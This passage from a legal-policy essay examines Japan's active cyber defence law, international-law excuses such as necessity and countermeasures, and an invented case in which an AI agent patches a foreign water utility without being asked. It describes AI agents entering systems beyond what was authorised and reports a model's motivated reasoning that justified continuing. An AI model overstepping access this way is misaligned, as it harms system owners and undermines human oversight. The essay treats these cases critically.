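The first public call to use the powers came within a month. Hackers had broken into a server rental service for currency traders run by the Japanese internet company GMO, and up to 26,739 servers may have been affected. Stan (2026) reports in *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* that the hackers demanded money and threatened to keep placing unauthorised orders through accounts at more than 70 brokers. On 24 October GMO refused to pay and asked the government to trace, block and neutralise the hackers' infrastructure.

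Some of the later debate was about whether GMO was important enough, since it is not a designated infrastructure operator. That status matters for the military's power, but the conditions for police action do not depend on who the victim is. In the blog post *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, the Japanese developer Jxck (2026) points out the more basic problem that the law has no procedure for such a request. A victim can report an attack but cannot commission police action against the attacker.

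In November the Japan Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Centre (JPCERT/CC) announced that it and foreign security companies had found about 1,000 servers suspected of being bases for AI-driven attacks. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), JPCERT/CC is tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most ran AI tools such as Artex, which is made for testing network defences. They seemed to be looking for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. The police might soon have this many targets, but searching for a weakness is several steps away from stopping a power station, and few of these servers would meet the law's conditions on that evidence alone.

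Japan does not appear to have publicly confirmed any operation under the new powers, and it may never do so. One section of Jxck's post is titled, roughly, "it will not be announced". The commission must report to parliament how many measures officers requested and how many it approved, so the public should at least learn those numbers.

### Criticism in Japan

Critics oppose the law for opposite reasons. In February 2025 the lawyer Yuichi Kaido, in slides for a meeting of citizens and members of parliament, said the bill would permit constant surveillance and called its power to disable servers an unconstitutional pre-emptive attack. In the slides, *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!*, Kaido (2025) also doubted that the police would respect legal limits, citing a notorious incident in which they had fabricated a case against a machinery company.

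*「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025) quotes a minister or official who answered the point about attacks in parliament by describing the measures as police work limited to the necessary minimum. The speaker said they should cause no physical damage or loss of a server's normal functions, and so should not escalate a conflict. But on the day the powers took effect, a senior government figure told TV Asahi that in cyberspace they were comparable to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, a Nippon.com overview, suggests that the authorities could flood an attacker's server with requests until it stops working. That would be hard to reconcile with the assurance given to parliament.

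Critics of the surveillance rely on the constitution's guarantee of the secrecy of communications. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara replied in March 2026 that the government would analyse only "mechanical data", under the commission's supervision (Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026)). Parliament had also added a clause requiring officials to respect that secrecy. But the limits may not last. Jxck quotes a minister as saying in November that some in the governing parties want to include traffic that stays within Japan.

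The opposition leader Yuichiro Tamaki has the opposite worry. On 27 October he said that the system might already be obsolete, because defenders' AI is restricted and attackers' AI is not, and he called for an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0" (Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026)). Opinion has probably shifted toward his view. In early November the government announced an emergency security package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies (SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026)).

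### The government's basis in international law

A Japanese statute can't give Japan rights on another state's territory. The government does not concede, however, that disabling a foreign server always violates sovereignty. The expert panel that prepared the law concluded in *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (2024) that whether a measure does so depends on its effects, purpose and target. Deleting one program might fall below Germany's threshold for a violation, but it would break the French rule. In *越境サイバー行動により生じる主権侵害の評価基準*, Yamaguchi, a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, suggests that states should try to agree on which kinds of operation violate sovereignty, since they can't agree on one general test.

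According to the National Cybersecurity Office's slides, even if a measure violates sovereignty, Japan will keep within international law by invoking "necessity" or a similar doctrine. The panel had also considered countermeasures, but found necessity easier to use in practice, because a state that takes countermeasures must prove that the other state wronged it first. Japan cannot invoke self-defence, because the law deals with attacks that fall short of an armed attack.

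The statute's conditions are looser than those of necessity or countermeasures. Serious harm to property is enough for a Japanese police officer to act under the statute, while necessity requires grave danger to an essential interest of the state. The hackers' threats against GMO's customers might well justify police action under the statute, but protecting currency traders from losses is hardly an essential interest of Japan unless those losses threaten the financial system. If the hackers' server is abroad, the Foreign Minister's check has to ensure that the police action also meets the stricter conditions of one of those doctrines.

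### Countermeasures

Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses an otherwise wrongful act if it is a lawful countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions. The most important condition is that the state against which Japan takes the countermeasure must itself have breached an obligation to Japan. A criminal gang's attack does not meet this condition by itself, but the gang's host state may have breached its duty of due diligence, which the Government of Japan accepts as binding.

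A countermeasure must also aim to make the responsible state comply with its obligations, so it can't be punitive or preventive. Sakai (2024), in *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a presentation to the panel by an international lawyer at Waseda University, stresses that this fits badly with a law meant to stop attacks before they cause damage. Yamaguchi sees two ways around this. Japan could treat the planting of malware as a wrong already committed, or rely on an earlier wrong that the state has not put right. The first is easiest to argue on the French view that unauthorised entry is itself a violation. But if Japan adopted that view, its own entry into foreign servers would always need a legal excuse.

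Under Article 52, before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the announcement and the offer. The text makes no such exception for the call to comply, though some governments, including Britain's, deny any duty to warn before a covert cyber operation. They have a fair practical point, because an attacker who is warned can move to another server. But a countermeasure that is kept secret permanently is unlikely to persuade the other state to comply.

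A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury. In the 1997 Danube case, the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of most of the river was out of proportion to Hungary's earlier breach, which was to abandon their joint project. If Japan deleted one control program in answer to an attack on its power grid, the response would easily be proportionate. Sakai points out that proportionality is harder to judge before any injury has occurred, because there is nothing to compare the response with. Some countermeasures are prohibited whatever the injury, including force, violations of fundamental human rights and intrusions into embassies' files.

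A countermeasure must also, as far as possible, leave the state able to resume complying with the rule it set aside. This favours changes that Japan can undo. An FBI operation on American soil, which removed Chinese-controlled malware from old routers, offers a technical model. Yamaguchi notes that the FBI first tested its commands on the affected router models, and that the setting it added to block reinfection disappeared when an owner restarted the router. Permanently deleting a program is less reversible, though the police could keep a copy. Article 53 requires a state to end its countermeasures as soon as the other state complies.

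Article 54 leaves open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures to help another. Nippon.com's overview predicts that foreign governments will ask Japan to neutralise attackers for them. Estonia has argued for such collective countermeasures and France has rejected them, so Japan's legal basis would be uncertain if it disabled a third state's server at the request of, say, the Philippines.

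### Necessity

Article 25 appeals to Japan because a state can invoke it even when the state whose rights suffer has done nothing wrong. Lawyers distrust it for the same reason. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and leaked oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and nobody protested. That was a rare emergency, whereas Japan wants to invoke necessity for what may become routine police work.

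The danger must threaten an essential interest, which would include working power, transport and banking systems. Sakai's examples of sufficiently serious harm include a large-scale power cut, a halt to all rail traffic and tampering with medical records that endangers people's health. The Dutch government, which Yamaguchi quotes, says that the harm must go beyond mere inconvenience and gives as examples a complete loss of internet access or a severe shock to financial markets.

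The peril must also be imminent. Sakai describes imminence as the last good chance to prevent the harm, so a state can act before any blackout occurs. The government gave parliament the example of malware that has infected household or office devices and regularly contacts its controllers, who could start an attack at any time. Yamaguchi thinks this could qualify, though he also cites research that finds no imminence if investigators know neither what will trigger the malware nor what it can do. The government's example seems too broad because dormant malware is common. If the ability to attack were enough to make danger imminent, Japan could claim an emergency most of the time.

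The hardest condition to meet will probably be that disabling the server is the only way to avert the peril. The International Law Commission's commentary rules out necessity if another lawful way exists, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. In the Danube case, Hungary's plea failed partly because it could have protected its water supply by other means. Japan could instead block traffic from the hostile server, install a patch, disconnect a machine or ask the host state for help. Yamaguchi counts only alternatives that would work, and would judge the choice by what officials knew at the time. That is reasonable, but Japan will then need a record showing what else it tried or why it had no time to try anything else.

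The measure must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state invoking necessity must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. Yamaguchi thinks Japan's plea would meet strong criticism if one of its own agencies had left a well-known flaw unpatched for a year. A private power company's carelessness seems less damaging to the plea, because a company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own.

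### A rented server in an uninvolved country

Suppose unknown hackers rent a server from a hosting company in Iceland and use it to control malware inside a Japanese electricity company. Nobody in the Icelandic government knows about it. At 5:30 pm, investigators in Tokyo discover that the malware on the electricity company's computers has been instructed to cut power to two million homes at 6 pm and is waiting for a final signal from the server in Iceland.

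Japan can't rely on countermeasures against Iceland. Iceland did not attack Japan, and a state that neither knew of an attack nor should have known has not failed in due diligence. Even if Japan could prove that the hackers worked for Russia, a countermeasure against Russia would not excuse a violation of Iceland's sovereignty. But if Japan tells Iceland about the attack and officials there refuse to act, Japan could argue that Iceland now knows and has broken its duty of due diligence, if Iceland is bound by one.

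Whether necessity holds depends mainly on facts that Japan could establish within half an hour:

| Condition | Japan's plea is strong if | Japan's plea fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | The malware has worked in a test and is set for six | Investigators found only dormant code of unknown purpose |
| Only way | Blocking the server would make the malware switch to a hidden backup, and neither Iceland nor the host answers | The electricity company can disconnect the infected machines safely |
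| No serious harm to Iceland | The server runs nothing but the hackers' software | The server also runs an Icelandic hospital's records |
| No substantial contribution | The hackers used an unknown flaw | Japanese officials had ordered the company to leave the flaw open |

The third condition raises a practical concern because customers of a hosting company often share one machine. Yamaguchi notes that when American forces attacked ISIS's online propaganda, the group's files were on the same servers as civilians' data, so the planners had to show that they could hit only the ISIS files. The expert panel told the government to prepare for mistakes, such as disabling an unrelated server or deleting a program the server needs to work.

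If the plea succeeds, Japan has a defence against Iceland's claim that it broke the law. Article 27 leaves open whether Japan must still pay for material loss. Japan probably should, because the hosting company did nothing wrong and Japan chose to protect its own power supply at the company's expense. Japan should also tell Iceland promptly, partly because there may be other hostile programs on the server.

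A standing agreement would avoid most of these problems. At the panel's first meeting on these powers, summarised in *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第１回）議論の概要*, participants said that identifying the attacking state is uncertain and that Japan should work with the countries where relay servers are located. If Iceland had agreed in advance that Japan could disable certain kinds of program after calling a duty officer, Japan would be acting with consent and would need no excuse.

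### Whether an agent could judge at machine speed

The panel said that defenders must share information within minutes or tens of minutes. An AI agent could compare programs, trace connections and prepare a deletion command faster than that. It could do so for all of JPCERT/CC's thousand servers at once. That would overwhelm any official who had to approve each case separately, so there will be a strong temptation to let the agent decide as well.

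The idea predates current AI agents. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked US National Security Agency documents, told *Wired* that the agency was working on MonsterMind, a system that would detect and block attacks and could strike back automatically. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries, so the system might hit the wrong one. Henning Lahmann's *Unilateral Remedies to Cyber Operations* (2020) finds a similar problem with self-defence and countermeasures, because states can rarely identify an attacker reliably and quickly enough to use them. The remaining option is necessity, which Lahmann considers too vague and easy to abuse. He would replace it in cyberspace with a special framework for emergencies.

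Countermeasures are poorly suited to an agent because they require first establishing that a particular state has broken international law. As the Claude espionage campaign showed, developers and intelligence agencies hold some of the evidence for this, and governments take weeks or months to assess it. An agent could help with the analysis but would seldom have the evidence in time. If it took countermeasures against a state that had not broken the law, its own government would be breaking the law.

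An agent may be good at the more technical judgements under necessity, such as when malware will run, what a deletion would break and whether another customer uses the server. But it could not decide with any authority how much Japan's interest in avoiding a short blackout weighs against Iceland's interest in controlling its own territory. AISI's investigators also found motivated reasoning in Mythos 5, which is discouraging because an agent told to stop an attack might convince itself in the same way that there is an emergency.

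Speed also weakens the plea of necessity, which requires that the act be the only way to prevent the harm. An agent that can enter a server in Iceland within a second can usually block that server's traffic in Japan just as quickly. If blocking would work, entering the server is not the only way. Fast automated defence in Japan therefore leaves fewer emergencies that justify entering a foreign server. The main exceptions are cases in which blocking would itself trigger the damage or the attackers could immediately switch to another route.

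Japanese law would not let an agent make the final decision. A designated officer must find that the conditions exist, and for a foreign server the Foreign Minister must be consulted first. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graded response plans, tests and exercises in advance, which would suit an agent well. The National Security Council could approve a plan for one campaign that lists the programs an agent may delete and the countries that have consented. The agent could then act at once within the plan and ask an officer about everything else. If a country has not consented, however, a plan can't establish in advance that a particular peril is grave and that nothing else will work. A person has to decide that at the time, and the agent's log should show what that person knew.

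### American and German plans

The United States is moving faster and with fewer published conditions. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use agentic AI for both disruption and network defence. *民間企業をサイバー作戦へ参加させる米国の新制度 ほか* (Iwai, 2026) reports that in August the government announced a scheme under which vetted companies may gather intelligence on criminal groups abroad and disrupt them. The companies would work under government direction and supervision, so their operations, and those of any agents they use, would normally count as the conduct of the United States, which would be legally responsible for them.

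The United States also relies less on necessity than Japan does, because it has never accepted sovereignty as a binding rule whose breach would need an excuse. Japan accepts the rule, so it needs an exception to justify any operation that breaches it. This makes Japan's system slower but gives a country like Iceland a legal standard to argue from.

Germany's legal position on foreign operations is close to Japan's. According to Yamaguchi, Germany holds that necessity may permit an active response in limited circumstances even when the conditions for countermeasures or self-defence are not met. Domestic law is the harder obstacle, because the German constitution leaves most police work to the federal states and the BKA still lacks the emergency powers whose absence kept it out of the PlugX clean-up. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to expand active cyber defence as far as the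 constitution allows, and Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt has proposed letting federal authorities disrupt attackers' servers, including those abroad. German lawmakers would do well to copy Japan's separate check on international law, and to improve on it by writing the stricter conditions of Article 25 into the statute for operations on servers in countries that have not consented.

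## An unrequested repair to a foreign water utility: a worked example

Japan's law lets officials enter foreign servers to protect Japan. An AI agent could also enter a foreign computer to protect the people who depend on it, without a request from anyone there. The following example is invented.

An operator in country A tells an AI agent to find industrial controllers with a known, dangerous flaw and fix every one it finds. At 2 am on a Sunday, the agent finds one at a water utility in country B that supplies 80,000 people. The controller requires a password, but the flaw lets anyone bypass it. The agent uses the flaw to get in, installs the manufacturer's corrected software, restarts the controller and leaves the engineers a note about what it changed. It copies no data and keeps no means of getting back in. The utility is not under attack, and nobody in B has heard of the agent.

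The operator and the outcome vary. The operator is either a small security company, acting on its director's orders, or A's national cybersecurity agency. The repair either works, pausing the pumps for less than a minute, or stops them for nine hours. In the nine-hour case, the sudden halt also bursts a water main and the utility tells its customers to boil their water, but nobody is hurt.

There seems to be no publicly known case of an AI agent making such a repair, although a successful one might never become public. People have done much the same with ordinary software.

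### Welchia and BrickerBot

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within about a week an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia searched for more computers to enter by sending out huge numbers of probes, which clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it took down the State Department's visa-screening system for several hours. The patch was genuine, and most of the harm came from making so many repairs at once. An AI agent would probably also make many repairs at once.

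BrickerBot, in 2017, was much more destructive. The year before, criminals had used the Mirai malware to take over cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords, then used those devices to knock websites offline. Someone calling themselves Janit0r responded with BrickerBot, which logged in to such devices and wiped them so that neither criminals nor their owners could use them. Janit0r told reporters that the program first tried to secure a device and destroyed it only if that failed, and later boasted of destroying more than ten million devices, a number nobody has confirmed. Customers of a small Californian telephone company lost their internet service, and tens of thousands of modems failed in India. To protect the victims of future attacks, Janit0r harmed people who had only bought an insecure router.

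Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that from 1998 to 2005 lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti worry that AI will again let less skilled people write destructive worms. If it does, it will also help people who want to do what Janit0r did.

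### Why a correct patch can stop a plant

A controller in a waterworks runs a short program many times a second. The program reads the sensors, works out what the pumps and valves should do, and sends them commands. An engineer usually has to stop this program to replace the controller's underlying software, and the pumps may then switch off. When a large pump stops suddenly, the moving water can cause a pressure surge strong enough to burst pipes. If the pressure then falls too low, dirty water can seep in through leaks, which is why utilities tell people to boil their water after an outage.

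Engineers update a controller when the tanks are full and someone is at the plant to run the pumps by hand. An agent might be able to read the tank level, but it can't see that a valve has been sticking or that a mechanic is working inside a pump.

Updating one computer can disrupt other systems connected to it. In March 2008 an engineer employed by the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed an update, with permission, on an office computer that exchanged data with the plant's control system. Restarting the computer reset that data. The safety system responded as if the cooling water had dropped, and the reactor shut down automatically and stayed offline for 48 hours.

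A repair that works can also invalidate a plant's safety approval. Some controllers have only one job, such as closing a valve if chlorine leaks. Engineers approve such a controller only for the software version and settings they tested. If an outsider changes the version, the utility may have to repeat the tests or take the equipment out of service, and the manufacturer may refuse to support it in the meantime. In the example, the successful repair could easily leave the utility with a day's extra work and a call to the manufacturer.

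The consequences may get worse as utilities cut staff. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI gradually to replace workers and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse a mistake. Their study covers AI that utilities choose to install, but a plant with nobody on duty on Sunday night has the same problem when a stranger's agent stops its pumps.

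### The crimes

Two treaties list the likely offences: the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. The relevant offences in the UN treaty, as given in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), are almost the same as those in the Budapest Convention. Both treaties leave punishment to their members, which must create the offences in their own law and may add certain conditions. Suppose A and B are bound by both treaties.

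*Illegal access* means intentionally entering a computer system "without right". The operator told the agent to enter every flawed controller it found, so the access was intentional, even though nobody in A had heard of this utility. (OpenAI's staff, by contrast, never meant their agents to enter Hugging Face.) The Council of Europe's explanatory report on its treaty exempts systems that allow free public access, such as a website, whose owner wants visitors. The operator might argue that this exemption covers a controller anyone can get into, but a security flaw is hardly the same kind of invitation. The offence is complete as soon as the agent is inside, whether or not the repair works.

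*Data interference* covers damaging, deleting or altering data without right. According to the explanatory report, "damaging" means a change for the worse, but "alteration" means any modification of existing data, so replacing bad software with good software is an alteration. However, both treaties let a state require serious harm, and in a state that does, the successful repair is not data interference.

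*System interference* is seriously hindering the working of a computer. It would not cover the nine hours without pumps, because the explanatory report requires an intent to hinder seriously, and the operator wanted the pumps to run. But the treaties only set a minimum, and some national laws are stricter. In Britain, a person who knowingly makes an unauthorised change to a computer and is reckless about whether it seriously disrupts a water supply can go to prison for up to 14 years. If B had that law, recklessness would depend largely on whether the director had ever asked what happens when one of these controllers restarts.

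The company may also be liable. Under the Council of Europe treaty, someone in a leading position, such as the director, must have committed the offence for the company's benefit. A repair made for publicity probably qualifies, but one made purely from public spirit might not. The UN convention requires liability for companies that take part in an offence and does not mention benefit.

If the operator is A's cybersecurity agency, the official who gave the order has done the same things to the same controller. According to the explanatory report, an act under lawful government authority is not "without right", so A can authorise its officials under its own law. But B doesn't have to recognise that authority. Under Article 5 of the UN convention, nothing in the convention entitles a state to perform, on another state's territory, functions that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

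| Version | Crimes under B's law | Crimes under A's law | Is A responsible for the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, repair works | Illegal access, and data interference unless B requires serious harm | The same, unless A requires dishonest intent or serious harm | No |
| Company, pumps stop | Illegal access, data interference, perhaps a reckless sabotage offence | The same, except illegal access if A requires dishonest intent | No |
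| Agency, repair works | As for the company, but the official may have immunity | Probably none if A's law authorised it | Yes on the French view of sovereignty, no on the British, unsettled in between |
| Agency, pumps stop | As for the company, but the official may have immunity | Probably none if A's law authorised it | Yes, except probably on the British view |

### Who may prosecute

Both treaties require a state to have jurisdiction over offences on its territory, which here covers A, where the director gave the order, and B, where the controller changed. The Council of Europe treaty also generally requires jurisdiction over offences by the state's own citizens abroad, if the act is a crime there too, but members can opt out. The UN convention makes that ground optional and adds two more, for offences against a state's citizens and against the state itself. B could use the last of these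 if the waterworks is public, but it already has jurisdiction because the controller changed on its territory.

Both treaties call for consultation when several states want to prosecute. Two countries can manage that, but the agent was ordered to fix every controller it found. If it fixes 3,000 across 40 countries in one night, the director may have committed crimes in all of them. The UN convention at least requires states to consider transferring their cases to one country. A would be a sensible choice, because the director, the agent's logs and any money for compensation are likely to be there.

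### Whether a good motive is a defence

Criminal law distinguishes motive from intention. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to free a trapped cat still intended to break the window. The basic offence of illegal access requires only the intention to enter, so a wish to help is not a defence.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention records opposition to making every intrusion a crime, because some intrusions did no harm and others had exposed security weaknesses. As a compromise, the convention lets each state add a condition, such as dishonest intent. In a state that requires dishonest intent, the director is innocent of illegal access, whether or not the pumps stop. States may also choose not to criminalise petty misconduct. But these exceptions are optional, and both treaties leave defences to national law.

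Some countries have recently reduced the legal risk for people who look for security flaws. In December 2025, Portugal created an exemption for security researchers who don't seek profit and who report what they find immediately. They may not alter data or disrupt a service, so the exemption would not protect our director. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people who access a computer solely for good-faith "testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. This policy covers repairs, but it is only an instruction to American prosecutors, and a court in B would have no reason to follow it.

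Many countries also excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater and immediate harm. This defense doesn't help on the facts so far, because no attack was under way and the director could have phoned on Monday.

In most countries, then, a good motive would only reduce the sentence. The reduction might be small, because the UN convention lets states punish an offence more severely if it affects critical information infrastructure. In a state that does so, the importance of the waterworks, which was the director's reason for acting, would also be a reason for a longer sentence.

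### Extradition

Under the Council of Europe treaty, an offence is extraditable if both countries punish it with a maximum sentence of at least one year. The UN convention also requires the act to be a crime in both countries, but leaves any minimum sentence to the law of the country that receives the request.

The optional conditions can make extradition depend on whether the repair works. Suppose A punishes illegal access only if it is dishonest, and data interference only if it causes serious harm. If the repair works, the director has committed no crime in A and A will normally refuse to extradite, but if the pumps stop, A can extradite the director for the same order. Even a director who knew these rules could not tell, when giving the order, whether it was an extraditable crime.

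Many countries don't extradite their own citizens. If A refuses to extradite the director for this reason, both treaties require it, if B asks, to hand the case to its prosecutors, who must treat it like any comparable case. The UN convention also allows A to surrender the director for trial on condition that any prison sentence is served in A.

A will not hand over its own official, and B might have difficulty prosecuting the official even if they entered B on a private trip. Officials generally have immunity in foreign courts for official acts, but states disagree about whether it covers a crime that an official commits on another state's territory without permission. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand convicted two of them of manslaughter that year, even though they had acted on official orders. Those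 two had entered New Zealand, whereas an official can run an AI agent without entering the state where it acts.

### Stopping, repairing and apologising

If the company ran the agent, country A did not commit the intrusion and owes no reparation for it. Once B has told A what the company is doing, A may, at most, have to stop the company from repairing anything else in B.

The utility can sue the company. Some legal systems, including Germany's, have rules for people who look after someone else's affairs unasked. Under German law, the helper must follow the owner's real or presumed wishes and, unless delay would be dangerous, tell the owner and wait for a decision. Someone who acts to avert an imminent danger is liable only for intentional or grossly negligent damage. But a helper who should have realised that the owner would object must pay for the damage even if the work was careful. If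 a court applied these rules, the company would probably have to pay for the burst main, because almost any water utility would object to a stranger restarting its pumps at night.

If the agency ran the agent and A broke a rule by entering, the Articles on State Responsibility set out the consequences. Under Article 30, A has to stop the agent if it is still looking for other controllers in B, and may have to promise not to send it again. Under Articles 31 and 34, A must make full reparation for the injury through restitution, compensation and satisfaction, alone or together.

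Restitution under Article 35 means putting things back as they were, which here would mean reinstalling the flawed software. B's engineers might want it back for a week, disconnected from the internet, because it's the version they have tested, though A could object that reinstalling it is a disproportionate burden with little benefit to anyone. The sensible form of restitution is for A to give the utility a copy of the original software and settings, with the agent's full log, and let the utility decide whether to reinstall them.

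Under Article 36, compensation covers damage that can be valued in money. If the pumps stopped, that includes the burst water main, the water tests and the overtime. If the repair worked, it includes the cost of inspecting and retesting the controller. Article 39 takes a victim's negligence into account only if it contributed to the injury. The restart burst the pipe, so the utility's neglect of the flaw should not reduce what A owes. A should not be able to deduct the value of the repair either, since that would make B pay for work it never ordered.

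Under Article 37, satisfaction is for harm that money doesn't cover, such as the affront to a state when another government controls its waterworks for four minutes. It can be an admission, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but it may not humiliate A. After the *Rainbow Warrior* affair, the UN Secretary-General ruled that France should apologise formally to New Zealand and pay it $7 million.

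The *Corfu Channel* judgment on Britain's minesweeping, the nearest court decision on an unrequested clean-up, gave a much smaller remedy. Britain had removed 22 mines, but the court rejected its defence that it was securing evidence and exercising self-help. The judges held that declaring the violation of Albania's sovereignty was satisfaction enough, and ordered Britain to pay nothing for the sweep. Britain used warships, so the case doesn't prove that a silent patch also violates sovereignty. But it suggests that B could expect little more than a finding in its favour if the repair worked.

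### Thanks and silence

Suppose the repair works and the utility's chief engineer sends A's agency a grateful email. B's claim survives because it belongs to the state, and a utility engineer has no authority to give it up. Under Article 45, a state loses its claim only if it validly waives it or, by its conduct, accepts that the claim has lapsed. In its 2005 judgment in a case between the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that a waiver must be express or follow unequivocally from the state's conduct.

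A minister's thanks would be stronger evidence that B had waived its claim. A minister who wrote "We are grateful that the flaw is gone" could still object to how it was removed, but "We welcome what your agency did and consider the matter closed" is a waiver. That waiver would settle only the claim between the two states, and B's prosecutors could still charge the official if B's law allowed it. A careful minister would thank A for the information in the log and reserve B's rights in the same letter. The Nauru case mentioned earlier suggests that B would not lose its claim by staying silent for a few months.

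Anger is a more likely reaction than gratitude. In 2018 a Russian-speaking administrator who called himself Alexey said he had broken into more than 100,000 routers that their owners had failed to patch, and had added settings to keep other intruders out. He left a contact address on the routers. He said about 50 owners wrote to him, and a few were grateful but most were furious.

### Necessity on someone else's behalf

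A could admit that it entered without permission and plead necessity, as Japan intends to do. Even if an attack had been imminent, the plea would suit this case poorly, because the danger was to B.

Necessity applies when a state must choose between an essential interest and another state's rights. The International Law Commission's commentary extends it to the interests of the international community as a whole, but one town's water supply hardly qualifies. Here the conflict is between B's interest in clean water and B's interest in controlling its own waterworks, and B's government can choose between them. It might prefer to accept the risk until Monday, or it might have left the controller open as a trap for hackers. If A could plead necessity anyway, any state could override another for that other state's own good, an argument governments have used to justify far more harmful acts than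 a software update.

The plea is stronger if A is also in danger. If the same controller can release untreated sewage into a river from which A's own towns drink, A is protecting an essential interest of its own, and the usual questions about timing and alternatives apply. Distress, a separate excuse under Article 24, does not apply. It covers people who act to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care, such as a ship's captain who, to save the passengers, enters a foreign port without permission. The people who drink B's water are not in the care of A's officials.

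### What country B may do

From mildest to most severe, B's main options are these:

- **A private inquiry.** B can ask A what happened and demand the log. It needs no proof for this, and its engineers need the log that same day.
- **A criminal investigation.** B can ask A to have the operator's records preserved, for at least 60 days under the Council of Europe treaty, while it prepares a request to see them. A may refuse if it thinks this would harm its sovereignty or security, and it probably will if its own agency ran the agent.
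- **A public protest.** This puts B's legal position on record. It also tells every criminal that B's waterworks use these controllers, so B should check the others first.
- **Expulsion of diplomats.** B can do this without giving reasons. In 2022 Albania broke off relations with Iran altogether after a destructive cyberattack on its government systems and gave the embassy staff 24 hours to leave.
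- **Sanctions.** B can cancel a joint project or a state visit whether or not A broke the law. To suspend a treaty obligation it would need to justify a countermeasure, and if A has stopped and offered to pay, there is nothing left to compel.
- **Prosecution.** B can charge the director or the official, in most cases without much hope of a trial.

If the agency's repair succeeded, a private inquiry and a firm letter from B seem about right. If the pumps stopped, B could reasonably protest in public and send A the bill. Expelling anyone would be excessive in either case, unless B has reason to think the repair was a cover for spying. B would naturally suspect this, because an intelligence service that wanted permanent access to a waterworks might also install an update and leave a friendly note. B can't rule out spying until its engineers have examined the new software.

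### If an attack is hours away

In a variation of this example, the agent finds a hidden program on the controller that will raise the chemical dose in the water to a dangerous level at 5 am. It is 2 am, and nobody at the utility answers the telephone. This is the strongest case for acting. We don't expect a passer-by to look for the owner of a burning house before breaking down the door. Here, the repair takes four minutes, eighty thousand people may drink the water, and nearly all of them would agree to the repair if anyone could ask them.

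Such cases may also become more common. Halstead and Righetti report that when they began their expert survey in July 2025, AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, and that the models became dramatically better at exploiting them in 2026. Several of the experts doubted that a four-month head start with a powerful model would give defenders enough time. In 2021 Dutch volunteers privately reported flaws in software made by the American company Kaseya. Although the volunteers and the company followed the rules, criminals used one of the flaws to attack up to 1,500 businesses while the company was still working on the last patches.

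Part of the reply is that the director has weaker evidence than the passer-by, who can see the flames. The director has only the agent's word for what the hidden program does, and AISI's investigators found Mythos 5 inventing reasons to believe whatever let it continue. The program might be a test, or part of the plant's own control software. If the agent is wrong and the repair goes badly, the agent itself will have cut off the water.

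There are also others to call besides the utility. Members of the Budapest Convention must have a 24-hour contact point for cybercrime investigations, and planting such a program is a crime. B may have a national response team with someone on call. The utility's internet provider might be able to cut the controller's connection without touching the controller, although that would not stop a program already running on a timer. To stop the program, somebody has to reach the plant, and B's police can wake its manager far more easily than a company in A can.

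If all of that fails and it is 4:30, the director should probably act, but should do much less than the agent did in the original example. Disabling the hidden program is a smaller and safer step than replacing all the controller's software and restarting it. A court in B could then reasonably acquit because the director prevented a greater harm. But the director should still have to prove this defence afterwards, with the call records and the agent's log. A general permission to make emergency repairs would mostly benefit people and agents who are too quick to see an emergency. If A's agency made the repair, A should explain itself to B the same morning and pay for whatever broke.

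### Lawful ways to get the flaw fixed

On the original facts there was no emergency, and the agent could have reported what it found. The usual practice is to tell the owner or manufacturer privately and publish the details only after an agreed period, often 90 days, to allow time for a patch. Sending a warning is not illegal access, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report expressly excludes merely sending an email or a file to a system. Agents should be good at this, since they can write to 3,000 utilities in one night, each in its own language. But staff at a small waterworks may not read the message or believe it.

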